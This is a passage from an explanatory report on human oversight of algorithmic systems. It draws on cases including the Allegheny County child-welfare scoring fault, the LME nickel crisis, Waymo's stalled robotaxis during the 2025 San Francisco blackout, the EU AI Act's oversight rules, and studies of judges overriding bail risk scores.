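The table compares this detector with three others. One of them has the average error rates that Li and colleagues found when they tested confidence scores on images, on the assumption that a pricing detector would do equally well.

| Detector | Emergencies caught | Normal hours with a false alarm | False alarms in 10,000 hours | Share of alarms that are true |
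|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 95% | 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 95% | 0.1% | 10 | 8.7% |
| Confidence scores, as in the image tests | under 40% | 5% | 500 | under 0.1% |
| Two independent detectors that must both fire | 90% | 0.01% | 1 | 47% |

Requiring two detectors to fire helps most, but only if they make different mistakes. Two programs that read the same request counts will both raise a false alarm after a concert. The errors of a request counter and a feed of police alerts are much closer to independent.

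Whether 100 false alarms are too many depends on who checks them. A company that covers 100 cities would get about 24 a day from the detector in the example. At ten minutes each, they would take four hours of staff time a day, which a round-the-clock watch desk can handle. A local manager whose phone rings at night for the same alarms will probably stop answering. The company could also respond to each alarm automatically with a mild cap on fares, which would apply wrongly in 1% of normal hours.

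Some systems hand a person every case they flag as unfamiliar. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes such a design, in which engineers can adjust how unfamiliar a case must be before the system hands it over. The algorithm may still do better than the person on some unfamiliar cases, especially those not far from its training data.

### The child-welfare scores that were wrong

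Some of the best field evidence on whether people notice a bad output comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

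The fault made database queries return zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some families got the wrong score. Zero is also the correct value for a family with no history, so a detector that looks for strange inputs might well have missed the error.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions with both the displayed and corrected scores. Their data covered 27,575 records, one for each child in 11,802 referrals, from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out cases where the worker had no choice, such as when the law required an investigation.

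Workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label according to the corrected score, the share they screened in rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% after. They screened in 66% of all cases that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Because the 66% includes the mistaken labels, the rate for correctly labeled cases must have been somewhat higher.

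The nine-point gap is modest. Workers still followed most of the wrong labels, though some of those families may have needed an investigation for other reasons. Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigation outcomes supported these decisions, as more than half of the screened-in families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

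The study does not establish whether workers noticed that a particular score was wrong, because someone who decided from the phone call alone would also seem to correct the errors. The workers apparently did not discover the underlying fault, since De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have done so if the tool had displayed its inputs. Many sensible overrides of individual scores therefore did not lead to an override of the tool as a whole. The workers also dealt with families like these every day, so the study shows how people handle a wrong output in a familiar situation, which is easier than handling an event nobody has seen.

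### Experiments with unfamiliar cases

Experiments can control which cases are unfamiliar to the model. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) used three prediction tasks with 1,296 online participants each. In two tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release or reoffend. The models had learned only from defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger ones were out of distribution. In the third task, participants guessed a person's profession from a short biography, and the model had learned only from the longer ones. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

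The table gives the accuracy of participants who worked without any help and of the model alone on the same cases.

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The model lost most of its advantage when defendants were unfamiliar, but people did not get better. Participants with the model's help never did significantly better than the model alone, even on these cases.

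In the two tasks about defendants, participants agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often on cases unlike its training data. Participants who never saw the model's predictions also matched them less often on these cases, which involved younger defendants, so the drop may not mean that participants recognized the cases as unfamiliar to the model. In the reoffending task, the drop was not statistically significant in two of the three groups that did see the predictions. In the profession task, participants tended to agree with the model slightly more on unfamiliar cases, perhaps because the short biographies gave them little information and they relied on the model instead. The participants were not judges, whose experience might make a difference.

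Chiang and Yin (2021) studied reliance under the same kind of change in a model's inputs in *You'd Better Stop!*. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get little feedback on a model's performance judge it by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This habit is risky for a manager overseeing a pricing algorithm, because agreeing with it on hundreds of ordinary evenings is no evidence of how well it will set prices on the evening of a bombing.

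In more recent experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, reported in *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants adjusted an algorithm's numerical predictions. Ideally they would change a prediction more when the case was unlike the training data. But participants who saw both normal and unusual cases adjusted the two by amounts that were too similar. They ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one kind. For example, if a model is typically wrong by 2 on normal cases and by 20 on unusual ones, someone who always corrects by 8 ends up wrong by 6 on the normal cases and by 12 on the unusual ones.

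A warning on unusual cases reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35% on average. A message confirming that a case was normal reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park et al. (2021) turned a detector's output into a confidence score for medical results, which helped participants disregard results with low scores. Both the messages and the score depend on inputs that look unusual, so neither would have helped with the crowd fleeing the bomb.

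### What makes recognition likely

The call workers in Allegheny County had information that the tool lacked. They heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which the fault had not affected. A worker could read about a family's earlier investigations even when the tool scored the family as if there had been none. If the worker's screen had used data from the same faulty queries, only the call could have revealed the error. The participants who judged defendants, however, had the same seven facts as the model, so they could add only their general knowledge.

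A problem is also easier to notice when something looks wrong. A worker who opens a file full of past investigations can see that it contradicts a low risk score. But a 22-year-old defendant doesn't look odd to someone who doesn't know that the model was trained only on older defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether displaying the tool's inputs would have helped. Workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

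People need time to notice that a case lies outside the model's training data, and time to learn what to look for. The call workers had time to inspect the records, and many had learned to read them before the tool existed. It is unclear whether staff hired later would do as well. Liu and colleagues' experiment had no time limit, but the median participant finished the whole task in 9 minutes and 22 seconds, or less than half a minute for each of the 20 decisions.

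A pricing manager whose screen shows only fares, requests and free cars is in much the same position as those participants. Police alerts and local news beside the map would let the manager see that a crowd is running from something. Checking them might take ten minutes, during which riders pay the surge fare. A temporary fare cap that starts with the alarm and lapses unless staff confirm it would limit what riders pay while the manager checks.

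## Giving operators the authority, training and time to act

Operators who recognise an emergency can do little about it if they lack the authority to act or have too many other decisions waiting. In March 2022, night staff at the London Metal Exchange lacked the powers and training they needed to deal with a price spiral. In December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco sent far more queries than the staff assigned to answer them could handle.

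### The nickel crisis of March 2022

Businesses around the world rely on the London Metal Exchange (LME) for the prices of industrial metals. In early March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed metal prices up, traders who had bet that nickel's price would fall had to buy it back to limit their losses. Their purchases raised the price and forced others to buy too, which is called a short squeeze. The price of the main nickel contract more than tripled between Friday 4 March and Tuesday 8 March.

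The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the London Metal Exchange (LME) £9.2 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes two automatic price bands on the LME's electronic platform, which rejected orders too far from a reference price. The dynamic band followed each new order, so it caught typing errors and faulty trading programs but let a steady climb through. The static band was five times as wide. *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that the static band's reference price changed only once an hour. The band therefore limited how far the price could move in an hour, even if every order was genuine.

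The static band had never blocked a trade in any metal until the early hours of 7 March. The staff watching the market overnight from Hong Kong responded by widening it from $2,350 to $6,000. During the day, their colleagues in London switched the bands off and on several times to keep up with the price. Senior managers spent that day debating whether to cap the price or stop trading and decided to do neither yet, but none of them asked how nickel could have risen so fast if the bands were working.

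| London time | Nickel price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18:59, 7 March | $50,300 | Electronic trading closes, with nickel up more than 65% in a day |
| 01:00, 8 March | | Trading reopens, with one or two people on duty in Hong Kong |
| 04:49 | $60,000 | Hong Kong staff switch off both bands |
| 05:44 | $70,000 | |
| 06:08 | $101,365 | The price peaks, a minute after senior managers begin discussing it |
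| 06:33 | $80,010 | |
| 08:15 | | The LME suspends nickel trading and later cancels the day's trades |

At $80,000, the LME's clearing house would have had to demand about $20 billion from its members that morning, and several of them would probably have defaulted.

### Who could do what that night

The Hong Kong staff were the most junior people on duty, but they needed no approval to switch off the bands that protected the market, and no written policy covered the practice. Only designated senior managers could judge the market disorderly and stop trading to protect it.

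The Hong Kong team had the managers' phone numbers, but little guidance on when to call because, as one manager told the FCA, the exchange did not want to be "prescriptive" with experienced staff. Nobody had told the team about the previous day's debate or asked them to call if the price kept rising. They sent the standard email alerts about price moves to inboxes that nobody monitored at night. Senior leadership learned of the rise by chance, when a board member woke at about 5:30 and saw the price on a phone app.

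The staff's training made a call even less likely. The exchange had taught them to look for error trades and malfunctioning trading algorithms and, according to the FCA, for no other cause of a disorderly market. People had placed that night's orders deliberately, and traders were contacting the desk to ask why the system was rejecting their bids. To staff with that training, the bands looked like a technical fault that kept customers from trading at the market price. When the team switched them off, one comment was that the price would be "decided by the market, decided by the traders, not…us".

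The Hong Kong team had a gap in their training, but they may have sensed that something was wrong. Clifford Chance reports that they raised the idea of a "circuit breaker" with staff in London on the morning of 7 March and also asked about switching off the bands. The London staff assured them that suspending the bands was fine.

In most of the emergencies described so far, people were slow to restrain an algorithm, but here they overrode an automatic rule that was working. In the volatile tin and copper markets of 2021, staff could not update the dynamic band by hand fast enough, so they began to suspend it as an "interim measure". The software could not suspend the dynamic band alone, so each suspension also removed the static band, which was the one built for wider trouble. An internal report in October 2021 warned that the market had no protection from error trades during these suspensions.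 The practice continued, and senior managers did not learn until about 9 March that staff had switched the bands off.

### Whether the bands would have helped

The FCA found that the LME's failings let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have. Staff had set the static band on 7 March to allow a move of up to $6,000 an hour. If it had stayed on at that setting, the climb from $60,000 to $101,365 would have taken almost seven hours instead of 79 minutes, and the managers would have been at their desks long before it ended.

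That would have given the managers more time, but they might not have used it. The day before, they had watched nickel gain more than 65% and had not stopped trading. On 8 March, the suspension came two hours and eight minutes after their discussion began. As the LME has pointed out, the FCA did not find that the bands could have prevented the disorder. The squeeze also came largely from private contracts outside the exchange, which nobody at the LME could see at the time.

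The exchange could have let night staff pause trading for fifteen minutes on their own judgement and required a senior manager's approval to switch off a band, the reverse of what it did. A mistaken pause makes traders who want to cut their losses wait, and staff who spend the night answering those traders' calls may be reluctant to pause trading. But a mistaken pause does much less harm than leaving a squeeze without limits for more than three hours.

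The LME has since introduced a daily price limit of 15% from the previous close, which takes effect without anyone having to intervene. On 7 March 2022 it would have capped the contract's price at about $33,000.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo operated about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes send a confirmation request to a remote employee before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood still waiting for answers.

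The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis and said people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The figure of 1,500 seems to be a count of stops rather than cars. The Voice of San Francisco traces it to Waymo data showing 1,593 stops. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 robotaxis entered the blackout area, so they stalled about twice each on average.

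City staff could not get through to Waymo either. They rang its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor tried executives directly and reached one almost at once, but the people handling the emergency didn't have that executive's number.

Waymo suspended the service that evening. At a city hearing in March 2026, it said it had not cancelled trips straight away because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure".

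Waymo says it introduced the requests for confirmation as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. But a human check that blocks the car until someone answers is safe only if the car can wait somewhere harmless, because a car stopped in the middle of a junction is itself a hazard.

### How one power cut swamps a team

The size of Waymo's remote team on the night of the blackout is not public. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The following example uses invented numbers, with one assistant for every 40 cars.

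Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars that each ask for help once an hour, and 25 staff who can each answer one request a minute. About 17 requests arrive per minute, so a third of the team's capacity is spare. If a power cut then makes each car ask six times an hour, 100 requests arrive per minute and the backlog grows by 75 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,500 requests are waiting, which would take the whole team an hour to answer even if no more arrived. If the power returns and the cars go back to asking once an hour, the staff can answer only about eight requests from the backlog each minute, so they need about three hours to clear it.

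That count assumes that a waiting car keeps sending requests. A stationary car meets no new junctions, so it is more realistic to assume that only moving cars send them. The backlog then reaches about 650 cars after 20 minutes and levels off at 750, when the 250 cars still moving, at six requests an hour each, send the 25 requests a minute that the staff can answer. At that point, each car drives for ten minutes and then waits for thirty.

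The team looked large enough because ordinary requests have unrelated causes, such as a delivery van in front of one car and roadworks in front of another, and so rarely bunch together. If requests are independent and average 17 a minute, more than 25 arrive in only about one minute in fifty, and the staff soon catch up. A manager who studied months of such data would conclude that 25 people were plenty. In a blackout, every car requests help for the same reason at the same time, so the requests are no longer independent and the peaks can be much larger.

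This is harder to notice in a larger fleet. With 2,000 cars and 50 staff, the team is even less likely to be overloaded in an ordinary minute, because random peaks are smaller relative to the average. But during the blackout, 200 requests arrive each minute, and 150 of them go unanswered instead of 75.

The company could quadruple its staff to 100, but most of them would have nothing to do on most days. It could also call in reserves, but an hour's notice is too long when the backlog builds within minutes. Because the requests are identical, a cheaper option is for one manager to decide that every car in the fleet should cross dark junctions without asking. This would replace thousands of case-level decisions with a single system-level one, but a bad instruction would go to every car at once.

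The company could also use the length of the queue as a trigger, so that nobody has to know that the cause is a power cut. It could start sending cars to the kerb once five minutes' work, or 125 requests, is waiting. In the example, the queue reaches that length in under two minutes.

Delays in real queues can be longer than in this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so operators who answer requests in order of arrival may help a car that still cannot move because another is in its way. Mobile networks also failed in the blackout, and a car without a connection cannot receive an answer however many people are on duty.

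### What Waymo changed

Waymo chose to make the decision for the whole fleet. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told the hearing that it can now tell cars about a regional outage, so that they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at unlit traffic lights. The company also said it had revised its emergency protocols, trained its hotline staff and begun to rank problems by urgency.

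KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. The company also would not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices, which would let cars avoid an emergency without a phone call.

The company's record since then has been uneven. On 1 March, the day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. On 4 July, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). California approved a large expansion in August (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). But on 17 November, the state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from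 freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

A day later, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). When forecasters warned of more storms, Waymo stopped all service in the city before they arrived, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, with no end date (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

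Within five days, the company went from using its override after cars got stuck to using it in response to a weather forecast. That is a clear improvement in speed, but a substation fire comes without such a warning. None of these incidents involved a citywide power cut, so they did not test the new instruction for dark signals.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also remain aware of automation bias and be able to reject an output or stop the system. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and its context of use.

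Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The LME's night desk would not have met the training and authority requirements if the Act had covered it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the Annex III uses. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. Annex III does not list ride-hailing fares, so Article 14 would not apply to surge pricing during a siege in a European city.

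Neither article says how many decisions one person may handle or how quickly someone must respond, so a company could staff its desk for an average day and believe that it complied. California's law on driverless cars, AB 1777, is more specific. From 1 July 2026, it requires companies to ensure that first responders can reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. That limit is easy to measure, but an operator who answers in time may still be unable to move the car.

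### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 of them and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice and cannot reliably tell how accurate an algorithm is.

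His second claim, which builds on that finding, is that requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable when the oversight doesn't work. For example, a welfare agency might want to buy fraud-detection software that critics have shown wrongly flags many honest families. The agency replies that a caseworker will review every flag. That promise gets the purchase approved, but each caseworker has three minutes per file and confirms nearly all the flags. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the vendor says the software only gave advice, and the agency blames the caseworker. If the agency hadn't been able to promise review, it might have had to fix the software or give it up.

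Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve that case.

One reply to Green is that Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a caseworker who approves everything in three minutes would not satisfy it. This reply holds only if somebody measures effectiveness. A regulator that checks only whether the agency has named a reviewer and written a training manual will pass the system in the example.

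Green's claim about human ability may also be too broad. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often did not follow wrong scores, but they had time and separate records, which the caseworker in the example lacks. Much of the research he relies on also concerns decisions about individual scores. Someone who pauses a robotaxi fleet in a storm only needs to see that conditions have become dangerous, not drive better than the software.

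In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable and argues that institutions should be designed with this in mind, much as democracies limit officials they do not fully trust. He sees human fallibility as a reason to add checks on overseers rather than to abandon oversight. His position is fairly close to Green's, since both want the institution to be accountable for whether oversight works.

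The nickel case gives that position some support. The FCA fined the exchange rather than the junior staff who switched off the bands. Its rules require an exchange to keep trading orderly in severe market stress, so having a person on duty is not a defence.

Green's demand for evidence can also be met, at least for failures that someone can anticipate. Before its fleet grew, Waymo could have worked out how many requests its staff could answer at once and held a drill for a power cut. A short squeeze is harder to rehearse, but the LME could have tested in one night whether anyone read the emails from Hong Kong.

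## How often operators overrule an algorithm, and how often they are right

An operator who has the authority, training and time to override an algorithm can still override the wrong outputs. Bail judges in one American city rejected nearly a fifth of an algorithm's recommendations, and most of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. Officials in Spain change only about one in twenty risk scores, but that rate doesn't measure whether they change the right ones. Sales forecasters do better, mainly when they make large changes for a specific reason.

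### The outcomes that nobody can observe

To assess an override, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. If an algorithm recommends detaining a defendant before trial and the judge releases the person anyway, court records will later show whether the defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again. But if the algorithm recommends release and the judge orders detention, the records can't show whether either would have happened had the defendant been released. Because of this selective-outcome problem, a simple count of right and wrong overrides covers only the lenient ones, and a judge who detained everybody would have no recorded errors.

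Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, that judges also react to things missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo. The defendants judges detain may therefore differ from those they release even when the scores match, so we can't assume that the detained defendants would have behaved like the released ones.

When defendants are assigned to judges at random, comparing strict and lenient judges can help estimate how many detainees would have offended if released. Suppose two judges see 1,000 defendants each. The stricter judge releases 700, of whom 70 (10%) offend before trial. The more lenient judge releases 900, of whom 126 (14%) offend. The offending rate rises by 4 percentage points when the release rate rises by 20, so a straight line through the two results gives a rate of 16%, or about 160 offenders, if all 1,000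 defendants are released. The stricter judge released 70 of those, so the other 90 must be among the 300 defendants that judge detained. The remaining 210 detainees would not have offended.

To get the algorithm's result, researchers can repeat this calculation using only the defendants whose risk scores fall below a cut-off. If the 700 defendants with the lowest scores would offend at a rate of 8%, the stricter judge did worse than the algorithm while releasing the same number of people. The numbers released have to match because a judge who detains more people than the algorithm would may be more cautious rather than worse at predicting who will offend.

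Researchers have to extend the straight line only a short way when they have dozens of judges, including some who release nearly everyone below the cut-off. A line based on only two judges would be little better than a guess.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this method in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Their data cover 37,855 cases, 27,503 defendants and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges worked shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges more or less by chance.

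An algorithm gave every defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrest produced a recommendation to detain, which about 16% of defendants received. The judge saw the scores, the recommendation and a report containing details that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and a full description of the charges. Judges generally used this report to decide before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes.

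The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They detained 12% of the people it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

Angelova and colleagues count a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends as misconduct. They estimate that for 90% of the judges, misconduct was more common among the people they released than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

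The paper also estimates that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The 90% figure has a standard error of 6 points, so the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is fairly secure.

Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%, with a standard error only slightly smaller than the 1.2-point gap. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the judges detained people who were less risky than those they released. Even at the lower rate, releasing everyone would have led to more incidents in total, because more people would have been free.

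The differences between judges persisted over time, so luck does not explain them. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after they adjusted for statistical noise. The algorithm was a simple points system and was not unusually hard to beat. A more sophisticated model that the researchers trained on the same inputs outperformed 95% of judges.

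The data stop in March 2020 because the city suspended the algorithm when the pandemic prevented staff from interviewing defendants in person. The city applied this system-level override just as conditions stopped resembling those in which it had developed and tested the tool. The study covers the three and a half fairly ordinary years before that, and ordinary conditions favour the algorithm most. It therefore doesn't show whether the same judges would have beaten the scores in the spring of 2020.

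### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the others, at similar points on the risk scale and for defendants who looked much the same in the data the algorithm used. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict performance. Police work was the only background that did, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

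That mixed group contains every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, because the data were too noisy to identify the best judges individually. On average, these judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the weaker judges raised it by 3.5 points.

To find the source of the difference, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's own inputs. The model captured the judges' usual habits but not whatever else affected a particular case. The decisions it predicted for the two groups had almost the same results. But the better judges' actual decisions had better results than the predicted ones, and the weaker judges' had worse. The better judges evidently made good use of information the algorithm lacked, while the others mostly added errors.

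The reports on defendants suggest which information was useful. Weaker judges were much less likely than better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. They also required money bail about 10 percentage points more often. Better judges more often attached conditions such as treatment for addiction or supervision before trial. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to demographic facts such as race.

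Weaker judges also became stricter after a defendant who was free awaiting trial was arrested for homicide or another serious violent offence. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The drop was mostly among defendants the algorithm rated as low-risk, and it had faded by the fourth shift.

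This result is awkward for anyone who relies on people to recognise an emergency. A shocking event prompts a pricing manager to stop a price surge, and the event bears directly on that decision. A shocking event also prompted the judges to override the algorithm, even though it was irrelevant to the next defendant.

### Whether the judges had other aims

A judge may look bad at predicting misconduct because the judge is weighing other goals too. The judge might release a parent of small children despite a fairly high risk, because detention would leave the children without care. The outcome measure would count any later arrest as a mistake and omit the benefit to the children. Researchers call this the omitted-payoff problem.

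Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly because it limits this problem. The city's law let judges consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas a judge passing sentence may also weigh punishment and deterrence. Some judges might still care about violence but hardly at all about missed hearings, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct and then weighted each type by its cost to society. With those weights, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The researchers also considered whether judges might accept more misconduct for the sake of racial fairness. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to leave smaller gaps than it did between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

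They also divided the cases by the defendant's race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so a preference for one of these groups is unlikely to explain the results. The tests do not cover family circumstances, so they do not rule out the example of the parent. The researchers accept that if judges did have such aims, the results would still show them falling short of their legal task, but poor prediction might not be the only reason.

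### Other courts

Other research supports the view that judges add noise, though it does not always favour the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who also used the random assignment of bail cases. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk, not just from the riskiest people. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it copied their general habits without their day-to-day inconsistency.

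The first randomised trial of a risk score in real courts gave a more modest result. Judges saw the score in some of the 1,891 cases and not in others. According to the review, they followed its recommendation in 70% of the cases where they saw it, but their error rates about reoffending did not differ significantly between the two groups of cases. A further analysis found that the algorithm alone would have been harsher than the judges and would have wrongly treated more people as likely to reoffend. The judges may therefore have prevented some unnecessary cash bail by rejecting its advice.

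The 90% figure therefore describes only one city and one algorithm. An override can be useful because the operator is skilled or because the algorithm is poor, and a company or court that buys a new tool may not yet know which is true. Angelova and colleagues' method can show which afterwards, but it requires thousands of cases, randomly assigned operators and an outcome that everyone agrees on. A ride company that has capped fares in a few dozen emergencies has none of these.

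### A recommendation as protection from blame

How often operators override also depends on what they stand to lose. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk was low or moderate. The algorithm still calculated risk the same way, so the recommendation contained no new prediction about the defendant.

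Lenient decisions nevertheless rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation. Some of that increase may have come from the policy's requirement that judges consider the risk levels, which some had perhaps ignored before. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. The size of the jump in judges' decisions there implied that they had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the policy. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright concludes that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. If judges had previously waived money bail in 50 of 100 such cases, they would now do so in 65 to 70.

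Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge, because when a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the official advice shares the blame with whoever designed it. The results fit this account, but the study could not observe blame directly. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it told them what the state wanted, or because following it took less thought. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people with a minor charge and no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low-risk. Judges had therefore probably not learned anything new about the defendants, but the rise is compatible with all three explanations.

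If Albright is right about blame, an operator who overrides loses the protection. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, describes the same incentive among Spanish officials. An official who contradicts the software has to write a detailed justification and carries the blame alone if the case ends badly. If the official follows the software and it proves wrong, people treat the harm as a flaw in the protocol. The incentive matters most in unfamiliar situations, where the operator has the least evidence for the justification.

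### The 95% figures from Spain

Overrides are rare in two Spanish systems, VioGén and RisCanvi. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes both. VioGén helps police decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend or behave dangerously in other ways.

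Police officers can raise a VioGén score by hand if they think the danger is greater. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that a 2014 study found they kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) gives the same figure from a report by the research group Eticas, which had only limited data. Both figures predate the new police protocol that Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced in January 2025.

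For RisCanvi, the evidence is one official's estimate. About 100 staff members act as validators, who decide whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues have entered. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps of the Catalan justice department says their decision matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". His estimate predates an update that the Catalan government was planning for 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025).

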